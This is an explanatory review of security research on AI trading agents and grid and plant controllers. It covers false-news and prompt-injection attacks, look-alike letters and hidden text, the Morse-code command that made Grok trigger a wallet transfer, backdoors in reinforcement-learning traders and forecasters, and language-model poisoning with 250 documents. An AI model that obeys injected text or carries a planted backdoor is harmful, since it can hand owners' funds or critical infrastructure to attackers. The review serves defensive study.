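| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

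They conclude that a stronger model is not a reliable defence. The overall averages support this, but they don't show that GPT-5 did substantially better than GPT-4o against false events, the most effective attack. GPT-5 ignored the arrest story for the two stocks in which it held no position, but was still often misled about the other three. It did worse than GPT-4o against invented indicators. With only five stocks, it is hard to know whether either difference would hold with more.

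The main experiments also helped the models by marking the false item as adversarial. In a separate test, the team placed unmarked false stories among the ordinary headlines and tried four models from three companies. The attacks succeeded 46% to 72% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, resisted every attack with the marker but only 54% without it. A security test that labels its attacks can therefore make a vulnerable model seem immune.

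Most of the main results still describe a small, old model. Wang and Saxena defend this choice by arguing that retail traders need cheap, fast agents because news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. That applies to an agent that races to trade on headlines, but theirs made only one decision per stock per day, so its owner could use a slower model that reasons for longer.

The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 would make the same mistakes. A better model can detect that a story is oddly worded or contradicts the indicators it was given, but it cannot tell from a well-written headline alone whether the police have arrested someone. This agent had no way to look anything up, and one that could search for confirmation might do much better.

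### Changes that people cannot see

Some attacks alter news in ways a human reader cannot see. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov tested two of them on a simulated trading system in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026). One replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the system did not recognise the company. The other added negative text that a web browser would hide but a language model would read.

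The system traded ten large US stocks over 14 months, combining a price forecast with a score for how positive the news was. FinBERT, a language model specialised in finance, produced the score. Without an attack, the system earned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% using the price forecast alone. The team then altered the headlines about one stock on one day and replayed the whole period, repeating this for every stock on each day it had news.

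The look-alike letters made FinBERT miss the company in 99% of headlines, and the final return fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The hidden text reversed the score of 66% of headlines and lowered the return by 3.2 points. The paper's abstract describes the losses as annual, but they cover the full 14 months.

An attack on a single day can greatly reduce the return because a changed trade leaves the system with different holdings and cash, which then affect its later trades. This also makes the damage erratic. The worst attack altered news about Tesla on 28 February 2024 and lowered the return by 17.7 points, while altering news about Nvidia the next day raised it by 4.6 points. Since the look-alike letters in effect delete a headline, comparing the attacks with random deletions would help show how much an attacker gains by choosing which headlines to target.

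The attack did much less harm when the system used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which still recognised the company in 88% of the headlines with altered letters. The attack changed the o3 system's return by only 0.5 points on average. Without an attack, the o3 system earned 16.8%, less than the FinBERT system's 19.2%. But one average attack would reduce those returns to about 16.3% with o3 and 15.5% with FinBERT, so an owner who expected one such attack in 14 months would do slightly better with o3.

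Cleaning the text also helps, because the attack depends on machines reading something different from what people see. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that restored the original letters in less than a tenth of a second per headline and stopped that attack every time. Attackers could use other look-alike characters, but software can search for those too. This method can't detect a false sentence written in ordinary letters.

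The attacker would also need to alter a headline before it reached the system, perhaps by working for a publisher or breaking into a website. Three of the four web-scraping tools the team checked left hidden text in place. Of 27 finance professionals it surveyed, 24 considered it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI model into a wrong trade.

### Campaigns that last for weeks

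An attacker who can post every day can learn which stories change a trading agent's decisions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a program, described in *AutoRedTrader*, that made small changes to real news, checked whether a trading agent changed its decision, and used the successful kinds of change more often. They tested it on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023.

The attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (27%). When the agent also received a summary of recent and historically similar price movements, the attack changed 11. This simple defence is promising, but the difference is only five decisions.

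Besides supplying false stories, the program changed part of the agent's own context to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which an outsider who can only post news could not do. Without this access, the attack changed 14 decisions. It also relied on false news making up 69% of the items the agent retrieved.

The attack reduced the agent's return only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other methods of generating false news changed fewer decisions, and the agent's returns rose under all of them, to between 40% and 53%. An owner who monitored only profits would have had little reason to suspect any of these attacks.

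Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, compared attacks on different parts of an agent by replaying stock prices from October 2025. One agent, which chose its own tools and steps, returned 7.8% for the month without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with fake news.

The team also rewrote the same agent's main instructions to reverse its trading preferences. Its return fell from 7.8% to 0.9%, the number of trades rose from 47 to 391, and at one point it had almost all its money in a single stock. This result is consistent with the finding that agents resist injected commands, because a command in a news item leaves the owner's instructions in place, while this attack changes the instructions themselves. To do that, an attacker first needs access to the operator's system.

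A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, was less affected by rewritten instructions, but it lost about 61% of its money when the attacker falsified the record of what it owned. It kept selling a stock it no longer held and so built up a large bet against a rising price. The fixed steps limited the harm from a bad opinion about a stock, but they relied completely on the account record.

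### Does adding more agents help?

Some trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents, in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements against the same false information on eight stocks.

In the star arrangement, three analysts separately studied the company, its price and market sentiment, and another agent combined their reports for a trader. In the chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to the trader. Both are hierarchical, because each agent reports to one further along. In the debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds, and the trader then read the whole discussion.

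| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Chain | 28% |
| Star | 9% |
| Debate | 74% |

The false story reached at least one intermediate report in every run. In the star and chain arrangements, later agents treated the story more cautiously, so the trader often did not act on it. In the debate arrangement, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus.

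An agent could resist every attack by never trading, so too much caution is also a fault. Without an attack, the star made about as many trades as the single agent, but that test produced trades in only one of the eight stocks. It is unclear whether the star would act on a true report of an arrest.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found a less consistent benefit. They compared four ways of organising three analysts, which separately covered prices, news and social media. In the first, the analysts voted. In the second, they passed reports along a chain, and in the third, they sent their reports directly to one central agent. In the fourth, they could revise their reports after reading one another's, before a final agent combined them. Each arrangement made 305 decisions, covering five assets over 61 trading days in early 2026.

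With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, every group arrangement resisted attempts to cause a purchase better than a single agent did. Across three kinds of attack, these attempts succeeded 70% of the time against the single agent and between 29% and 48% of the time against the groups. But the best arrangement depended on the attack. Under voting, fake news succeeded only 0.7% of the time when it was meant to cause a sale, but 44% of the time when it was meant to cause a purchase.

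A majority vote protects against one misled analyst only if the two honest analysts agree. On 45% of the relevant days, at least one of them was already voting to buy. If the other voted to hold, the misled analyst's vote created a two-to-one majority for buying.

Changing the model could also reverse the result. When analysts revised their reports together, fake good news succeeded 14% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 85% of the time with Qwen3. The Qwen3 figure comes from only 48 decisions, because on most days those agents would have bought anyway.

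No arrangement of agents helped much if the attacker controlled the one that made the final decision. In a system where a risk manager decided last, commands that overrode its safety rules succeeded 96% to 99% of the time. The typical successful attack of this kind still caused no financial loss, because the changed decision often left the holdings the same. For instance, a decision to sell has no effect if the account holds nothing to sell and short selling is not allowed.

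Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, are the most optimistic about groups of agents. They replayed one month of trading in Apple shares from late 2021 and added fake negative posts, which made up 15% to 75% of the social media posts the agents read. The attack reduced a single agent's return by 5 to 6 percentage points, and that of a group with three analysts and one coordinator by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

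Two designs did better still, with neither losing more than 1.3 points. One had separate agents look for reasons to buy and reasons to sell, and the other compared the analysts' reports in pairs and gave less weight to outliers. The general pattern was the same with a second language model. However, Apple's share price rose that month, so selling on false bad news meant missing a gain. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved the owner money.

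The three studies disagree most about central decision-making and discussion. Wang and Saxena got their best result from a star layout, in which one agent combined the reports, but the central agent studied by Na and colleagues was often the easiest to mislead. This may be because the star had a separate trader after the agent that combined the reports, which added another check. Discussion made no difference in Wang and Saxena's debate, but Sua and colleagues had good results when they required some agents to argue the opposite case. Groups seem to help much more when their members have different evidence or a clear duty to question a claim than when they simply repeat one another.

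### Comparing the success rates

The studies use similar terms for different measurements, so a higher success rate in one does not mean that its attack is more dangerous.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the study measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One public post | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% for false information, 14% for commands |
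| Rizvani and colleagues | Headlines about one stock on one day | Change in return over 14 months | 3.7 or 3.2 points lower on average |
| Liu and colleagues | Daily news and part of the agent's context | Any change in the daily decision | 27% |
| Yan and colleagues | News, or the agent's own instructions | Return over one month | From 11.6% to 5.3%, or from 7.8% to 0.9% |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of the news or posts, or one agent's instructions | Causing the exact action the attacker wanted | 19–22% for fake news, 24–30% for commands in posts |
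| Sua and colleagues | 15–75% of the social media posts read | Change in return over one month | 5–6 points lower for a single agent |

The same set of decisions can produce different rates. Suppose an agent would normally buy on 30 days, hold on 50 and sell on 20. An attacker who wants it to sell turns 20 of the holds into sales and 15 of the purchases into holds. Wang and Saxena would count all 35 changes and divide by the 100 decisions, which gives 35%. Na and colleagues would count only the 20 new sales and divide by the 80 days on which the agent would not normally have sold, which gives 25%.

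The last two columns also show that false news does not always work better than commands. In the study by Na and colleagues, commands hidden in social media posts did slightly better than fake news articles, although the difference could be due to chance. The two attacks went to different analysts, so this was not a direct comparison. Still, the result does not support the idea that trading agents in general can resist injected commands.

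All six studies used simulations or past prices. None measured how other traders would respond to an agent's mistake, or how quickly a publisher or company would correct a false story.

### Thefts from agents' wallets

In the clearest thefts from real language-model agents, attackers have used commands rather than false news. On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a message on the social network X to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, trigger a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

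The money was in a wallet provided by Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to messages. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, a Bankr developer said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. This rule is reasonable for people who write their own posts, but Grok writes replies at the request of strangers, so anyone who could influence its replies could potentially spend its money.

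A second permission removed the remaining limits. The wallet held a Bankr membership token, which gave it wider rights to transfer funds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* and the security company Giskard (2026) both report that the attacker first sent the token to the wallet. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker identified it there beforehand. If the attacker did send it, a stranger could expand the wallet's permissions without its owner's consent.

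Most accounts say the attacker wrote the command in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it and pass it to Bankr's bot. This detail is second-hand because the attacker deleted the message and nobody has recovered the exact text, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet*. The attacker later returned 80% of the funds, according to *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* on ThreatCluster, a news-summary site.

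Translating a message is normally harmless, and it became dangerous here only because Bankr accepted Grok's resulting post as permission to move money. Requiring a person to approve transfers to unfamiliar wallets would probably have prevented the theft. Better judgement about news would not have helped, because the theft didn't depend on Grok relying on false information or making a bad investment decision.

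An earlier loss shows why it matters how a command reaches an agent. On 18 March 2025, 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, left a wallet used by AIXBT, an AI agent that reportedly traded cryptocurrency. Na and colleagues cite the case as one in which adversarial inputs steered an agent into paying an attacker. According to the incident record they cite, the alleged fraudulent prompts came through AIXBT's dashboard, its operators' control panel, rather than in a public message from a stranger. If so, the attacker had already got into a system the agent was supposed to obey, and training the agent to distrust strangers would not have protected it.

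## Can an attacker get in through training data, suppliers or connected tools?

A learned model depends on its training data, its supplier and, if it is a language-model agent, the documents and tools its owner connects to it. An attacker who corrupts any of these can set up a wrong decision well in advance, sometimes without tampering with a live sensor or news feed.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

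Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. The crudest kind makes the model worse all the time. If an attacker inflates a year of evening demand records by 10%, a model trained on them will forecast too much demand every evening, and the operator will probably notice within days.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. To plant one in a demand forecaster, an attacker could add a faint pattern to a few past readings and replace the demand figures that followed with falsely low ones. The model would still learn the normal relationships from the clean records, but it would also learn from the altered ones that the pattern comes before low demand.

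Ordinary testing misses a backdoor like this because testers usually measure a model's average error on data held back from training. If none of that data contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the score, and even a few triggered records would barely change it. For example, if the model is normally wrong by 5%, but by 50% on the one record in 10,000 that contains the trigger, its average error is 5.0045%. Searching for the trigger is also difficult because the tester doesn't know which readings it involves or what it looks like.

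### A backdoored Bitcoin trader

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, planted backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents, including one that traded Bitcoin in a simulation. Their attacker waits until the agent finishes a practice run, then adds the trigger to a few of the recorded states and changes the rewards. In a state with the trigger, the new reward is, in theory,

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s').$$

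The first term is 1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action, $a^+$, and 0 otherwise. *V*(*s′*) is the expected future reward from the next state. To value an action, the training algorithm adds γ*V*(*s′*) to the immediate reward, which cancels the second term. The total is 1 for the attacker's action and 0 for any other, regardless of what happens next, so the agent learns to take that action even when doing so loses money. A correction to the previous reward stops the false values from changing how the agent behaves in ordinary states.

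In the Bitcoin simulation, the agent took the action the attacker had chosen every time the trigger was present. When the trigger was absent, the agent earned about as much on average as an agent trained on clean data, although returns varied widely. The attack altered as little as 0.0006% of the training observations.

However, Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the computer that trains the agent and can read and rewrite its records. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to steal, but a backdoor can keep working after the owner has removed the attacker.

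### Backdoored forecasts in local grids

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, tested a similar attack on four simulated local grids with 13 to 123 buses. A neural network forecast the next day's output from sources such as solar panels, and an optimiser used the forecast to plan how to run the grid. The attacker first worked out the hours in which a wrong forecast would cause the most damage. For those hours, it chose a false forecast based on real past days so that it would look plausible.

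The table gives averages over the four grids. Excess cost is how much worse the result was than a plan made with perfect knowledge of the day. For voltage control, "cost" means power losses and penalties for bad voltages.

| Task | Excess cost, clean model | Excess cost, backdoor triggered | Voltage violations, clean model | Voltage violations, backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
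| Lowest-cost supply | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric-car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In one case on the 33-bus grid, the triggered forecast overestimated solar power. The batteries did not charge enough beforehand, so the grid bought electricity at peak prices and cut off some of the cars that were charging. When the team assumed that the grid could not restrict charging, the optimiser found no workable plan.

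Without the trigger, the backdoored model's average error was only 4% to 6% higher than the clean model's on three of the grids, and 16% higher on the smallest. An owner would have no clean model to compare it with. Two anomaly detectors were no better than random guessing at identifying the poisoned data.

The attacker still has to get the trigger into the forecaster's live input, so this route may need two break-ins. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as having no access to the model's internals, but their method trains the forecaster and the trigger together, which fits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider who can only insert some data.

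*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes a 2026 experiment with printable triggers on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. A controller that uses cameras could therefore receive a trigger from an object in view rather than over a network.

### Controllers that retrain on their own data

The Google cooling policy retrained every day on all the data it had collected. Retraining lets a controller adapt to worn equipment or a new season, but it also lets an intruder who can falsify readings change the model without breaking into the training computer.

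Suppose a controller records its state every five minutes, and an intruder falsifies one hour of records a day for 30 days. That corrupts 360 of the month's 8,640 records, or about 4%, and they stay in the training set after the intruder has gone. The intruder could also raise a flow reading by 0.1% a day. Each day would look much like the last, but after 100 days the reading would be more than 10% too high.

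The controller's choices can preserve the error. If false data makes an efficient pump setting look wasteful, the controller stops using that setting and collects no new data about it. Google's policy sometimes tried settings with uncertain results, which would help correct such errors.

Experiments on forecasting models suggest that attackers can get in through training data. *Data Poisoning* (2024) cites work by Liang and colleagues, who altered the demand records, the temperature records or both in a forecasting model's training data. All three attacks worked, even with detectors in place. The paper also describes an attack on federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The attacker controlled some of the participants and sent poisoned updates to the central server.

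Operators need to keep retraining their models, which would otherwise become less accurate as operating conditions change. CISA recommends updating models with new operating data, testing them in simulation before deployment and keeping a known good state to return to. But restoring an earlier model helps only until the next retraining unless the operator also removes the poisoned records from the training data.

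### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model. Researchers had assumed that this was necessary, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

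In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came before random text. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

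The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers adjust an already trained model with a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

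A trading agent built on a language model could inherit a backdoor from data its owner has never seen. But in their main experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's best, and none of their experiments tested a controller. They did not check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage survives realistic safety training, or whether a complex action, such as placing a particular trade, would need more documents. In a smaller test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

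Anthropic also points out that getting 250 documents into a developer's dataset is harder than writing them. Even if an attacker succeeds, the developer can still inspect both the data and the finished model.

### Suppliers and their updates

A utility that buys a controller usually has to trust the supplier's account of how it trained the model. The utility may also have to accept a permanent internet connection. According to CISA, some industrial devices with built-in AI need internet access to work, and suppliers may not reveal every function that connects to outside systems.

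An attacker who breaks into one supplier could reach many customers through a single update. In the earlier payoff formula example, a successful attack on one well-protected site would bring in $300,000, but the attack was not worth trying. Suppose a supplier updates 40 such sites at once, so *G* is $12 million. Even if the attack costs $100,000 and has only a 2% chance of success, with the same 5% risk of a $1 million penalty, the attacker's expected gain is $90,000.

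CISA gives no example of a malicious update spreading through AI controllers, so this risk is inferred from how suppliers distribute software. Installing each update at one site first would catch a version that fails immediately, but not a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered.

CISA advises buyers to ask suppliers for:

- details of every AI feature, including where its model runs
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product
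- a warning if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice or take a wrong action
- clear rules on where the plant's data goes and whether the supplier may train on it
- a version that runs on site, or at least without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud
- the ability to turn AI features off.

A list of components can identify a model but cannot show whether it contains a backdoor. The last two demands may be more useful, because they limit what a corrupted model can do even if nobody detects the corruption.

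For cloud services, CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. This protects the equipment if an attacker takes over the cloud service, but it also means the model can only advise, since somebody has to carry its recommendations back to the plant. The exported data also needs protection, because an intruder could use it to plan a more precise attack.

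### When an agent reads the plant's paperwork

When a language-model agent is connected to industrial tools, text it reads could lead it to send commands to them. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes one way to connect them. Factory machines publish a list of functions that other software can call, and an agent can access those functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to tools. The agent reads information, calls a function, reads the result and continues until it reaches its goal.

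Anything an AI controller reads during a task may contain an injected instruction. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which covers computer networks, lists support tickets, logs and operating procedures among the possible carriers. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) sets up similar attacks through the reference documents that models use for industrial tasks such as writing work orders and inspection reports.

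*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a tampered work order that tells an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line to clear a fault code. A human engineer might ask who wrote the order. If the agent follows it, the control software accepts the command because its format is correct, even though it could overload other lines or cut off part of the grid.

The connection between an AI agent and its tools can add weaknesses. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found that MCP let a tool claim permissions without proving that it had them, and that trust could spread between tools connected to the same agent. An attacker could then use a document reader to reach a more powerful tool. The paper's proposed fix reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% in general tests without industrial equipment.

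*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as the operators of a simulated nuclear power plant. Five agents with different roles ran the control room. An attacker could send up to ten messages per session, either by posing as an outsider, a colleague or a vendor, or through a compromised program that the operators consulted. After each message, the attacker received a short summary of its effect. An attack succeeded only if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

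The team replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded against each model. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. In a larger test, the attacker wrote new messages for each of two models and succeeded in 24% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 38% against Claude Haiku 4.5. When the attacker used the compromised program to request a high-impact action, the success rates were 28% and 48%.

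Adding ten safeguards lowered the overall rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 27% to 20%, but the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose slightly, from 36% to 39%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the safeguards depended on agents stating their actions in a structured form, which Claude did less often. The plant was a simple text simulation and the models were small, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the best current models would fail in a real control room.

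Defenses that independently check each action have done better in tests. In *SiLR* (2026), a verifier examined every action an agent proposed for simulated energy systems, and none of 60 attacks succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%.

Such a check also needs correct information. In Rafy's simulation of a 14-bus grid, the checking program approved 30% of unsafe commands when the power lines could carry 20% less than its records indicated. A false rating in a supplier's datasheet could create the same mismatch, though Rafy did not test this, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions would find none. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier tests of language-model agents in power systems, including those by Rafy and by Lee and colleagues, and reports that none corrupted the evidence used by both the agent and its safety check.

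### Access and timing

These routes differ in how much access an attacker needs and how long the attack takes to produce results. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on how each attack works.

| Route | Access needed | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a document or log | Ability to place text where an agent will read it | Minutes to months, or never | Simulated control room |
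| False data for retraining | Control of some readings or records, perhaps for weeks | Until the next retraining or later | Forecasting experiments |
| Backdoor in a controller | Access to its training, then a way to deliver the trigger | Until the owner deploys the model and the trigger appears | Simulated trading and grids; a real robot |
| Poisoned web pages | Ability to publish pages that a developer collects | Until the developer releases a new model, probably months | Language models trained for the experiment |
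| Supplier's update | Control of the supplier's models or software | Until customers install the update | Argument only, for AI controllers |

Planting an instruction takes the least access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker only has to put text in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a database record. But *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that the attacker cannot control whether or when the agent reads it. This is a serious drawback for an attacker who needs to buy shares just before the agent makes a mistake.

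A backdoor takes more work, but the attacker can choose when to use it. This would suit a state that wants to be able to disrupt a grid during a future crisis. It would appeal less to a criminal who needs money soon and may not make any if the owner replaces the model first.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) argues that attackers are more likely to falsify a grid controller's inputs than to corrupt its model, because operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm. That is a good reason to expect false readings first. But if the controller retrains on those readings, they eventually corrupt the model too, and the secure copy is of an earlier version that the operator no longer uses.

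## When does one false signal disrupt a whole market or grid?

The damage from a false signal can spread when many controllers react to it in the same way and each reaction changes what the others observe. If a thousand trading agents sell the same share, for example, its price falls, and every program that monitors the price receives the fall as a new signal. Without this feedback, a fooled controller may harm only its owner, as when a thousand thermostats misread the temperature of their own rooms and each household wastes some heating.

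### How a small shock grows

Suppose that whenever a price falls by 1%, trading programs sell enough to lower it by a further *g* per cent. A first fall of size *s* leads to another of *sg*, then another of *sg*², and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is

$$s(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{s}{1-g}.$$

A 1% fall becomes 2% if *g* is 0.5 and 10% if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the last, and the fall continues until new buyers arrive, the exchange pauses trading or the programs have nothing left to sell.

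*g* grows when more programs react alike or when each sale moves the price further. The same sale moves the price further when buyers withdraw, so a market that absorbed a shock in the morning may amplify an identical one in the afternoon.

Herding means that many agents take the same action at about the same time because they share models, data or rules. If enough agents sell on a false headline within a few minutes, the price can crash even if none of them reacts to the drop.

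### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. In September 2010 the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets, published a joint report on the causes. Worries about European government debt had already made traders nervous that day. Orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, had shrunk to less than half their level in the morning. The regulators then describe this sequence:

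1. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. By about 2:41 they were selling them again, largely to one another.
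3. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although much of the new volume was the same contracts changing hands.
4. In the next four and a half minutes the E-mini fell by more than 5%, and the orders to buy it almost disappeared.
5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

The disruption had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading when they detected extreme prices, which left hardly any orders in some stocks. A few shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

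The fund's program used trading volume to judge whether the market could absorb more sales. Volume became a misleading signal once other programs reacted to the fund's sales, without anyone having to deceive the program.

Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, was also sending false signals that day. US authorities charged him in 2015 with spoofing the E-mini. His software kept large sell orders slightly above the best price and moved them whenever the price moved, so other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. According to the CFTC, these orders at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the book and contributed to the imbalance before the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

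Sarao's guilty plea did not settle how much he contributed to the crash. The 2010 report explains the crash without mentioning him, and he switched off the software at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the full order book and thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They found that a large sale in a nervous market could explain it. Hours of false orders may still have played a smaller role by making buyers more cautious. But Sarao used the same method on many other days without a crash, which suggests that market conditions mattered more than the false signal.

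### Cascades in power grids

A failure can spread through a grid because, when a power line disconnects, its power shifts to the lines still connected. Suppose three parallel lines carry 80 megawatts each and can safely carry 100. If one disconnects, the other two carry 120 each, and their protective devices may disconnect them as well. If the lines had carried 60 megawatts each, the remaining two would have carried 90, and the failure would have stopped there.

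Disturbances can also spread through voltage, as one did in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to a factual report published that October by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the voltage in Spain had been rising when some generation near Granada disconnected shortly before 12:33 pm. More plants in the south and west disconnected within about 20 seconds. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and pushed other plants past the limits at which they disconnect to protect themselves.

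The loss of generation then made the grid's frequency fall. Automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance, but this also reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The grid lost its links to France and collapsed about half a minute after the first large disconnection, which is too fast for an operator to overrule a controller.

Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. The devices that disconnected the plants followed fixed settings, and the companies involved still dispute who should have provided more voltage control. The blackout is evidence of how quickly a cascade can spread through a grid, but it doesn't show that a false signal could start one.

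In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated an attacker who switches many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners, at the same time. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer peak, a sudden 1% rise in demand set off failures that cut off 86% of the load. A year later, in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick tested such attacks on a model of a North American grid with over 5,000 buses and more of the protective equipment that real grids have. The attacks could still split the grid or force operators to cut off some customers, but the protections withstood many attacks and prevented a complete blackout.

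AI controllers could create a similar risk without an attacker taking over any device. A false reading at one plant affects only that plant, so an attacker would need a signal that many controllers share, such as an electricity price or a supplier's forecast. If a false price made 100,000 home batteries charge at once at 5 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 500 megawatts. No such attack is publicly known, and operators of large grids keep reserves for sudden changes of that size.

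### What trading-agent designs leave out

In markets, a shared signal can be as simple as a headline. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied what happens when hundreds of language-model agents read the same headline. They first rated 15 published trading-agent designs, chosen from 127 candidate papers, on a scale they call FARSIGHT. The scale has four measures of how well a design copes with a market shock and five of its security.

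No design received full marks on any of the four shock measures, and 12 of the 15 scored zero on at least one. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None both records a news item's source and requires a second source before acting on it. The designs received full marks on only 9 of 75 security ratings, each time because the design left out the vulnerable feature.

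The model can be slow to respond. TradingAgents, the most popular of the designs, took over four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

A low rating means only that the paper does not describe a safeguard. A company that builds on the design may have added one. Wang and Saxena also audited the code released by seven of the 15 teams. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, searched each release three times for evidence, and where the results differed, a separate reading of the code was used to resolve the difference.

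The code-based ratings matched the paper-based ones in 39 of 63 cases. The code did better in 21 cases, often because none of the releases could place an order with a broker. It did worse in three, all for QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that the released code lacks. Two releases ran model-written code on the operator's own computer without isolating it. None of the seven releases enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account has to add these protections.

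### How three models reacted to hoaxes

Wang and Saxena measured how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, trade on false news. They gave each model 108 market situations and asked about each situation three times. The account always held 300 shares, but the stock, the latest price change and whether the position was already losing money varied. Half the situations included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

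The team also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One, a fake press release about the technology firm Emulex in 2000, cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

| False item | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
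| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the invented report, they nearly always sold everything. More encouragingly, Luna usually replied that the news in the tweet and the Pentagon report needed confirmation. It was much less cautious about the press release, which looked like an official company statement.

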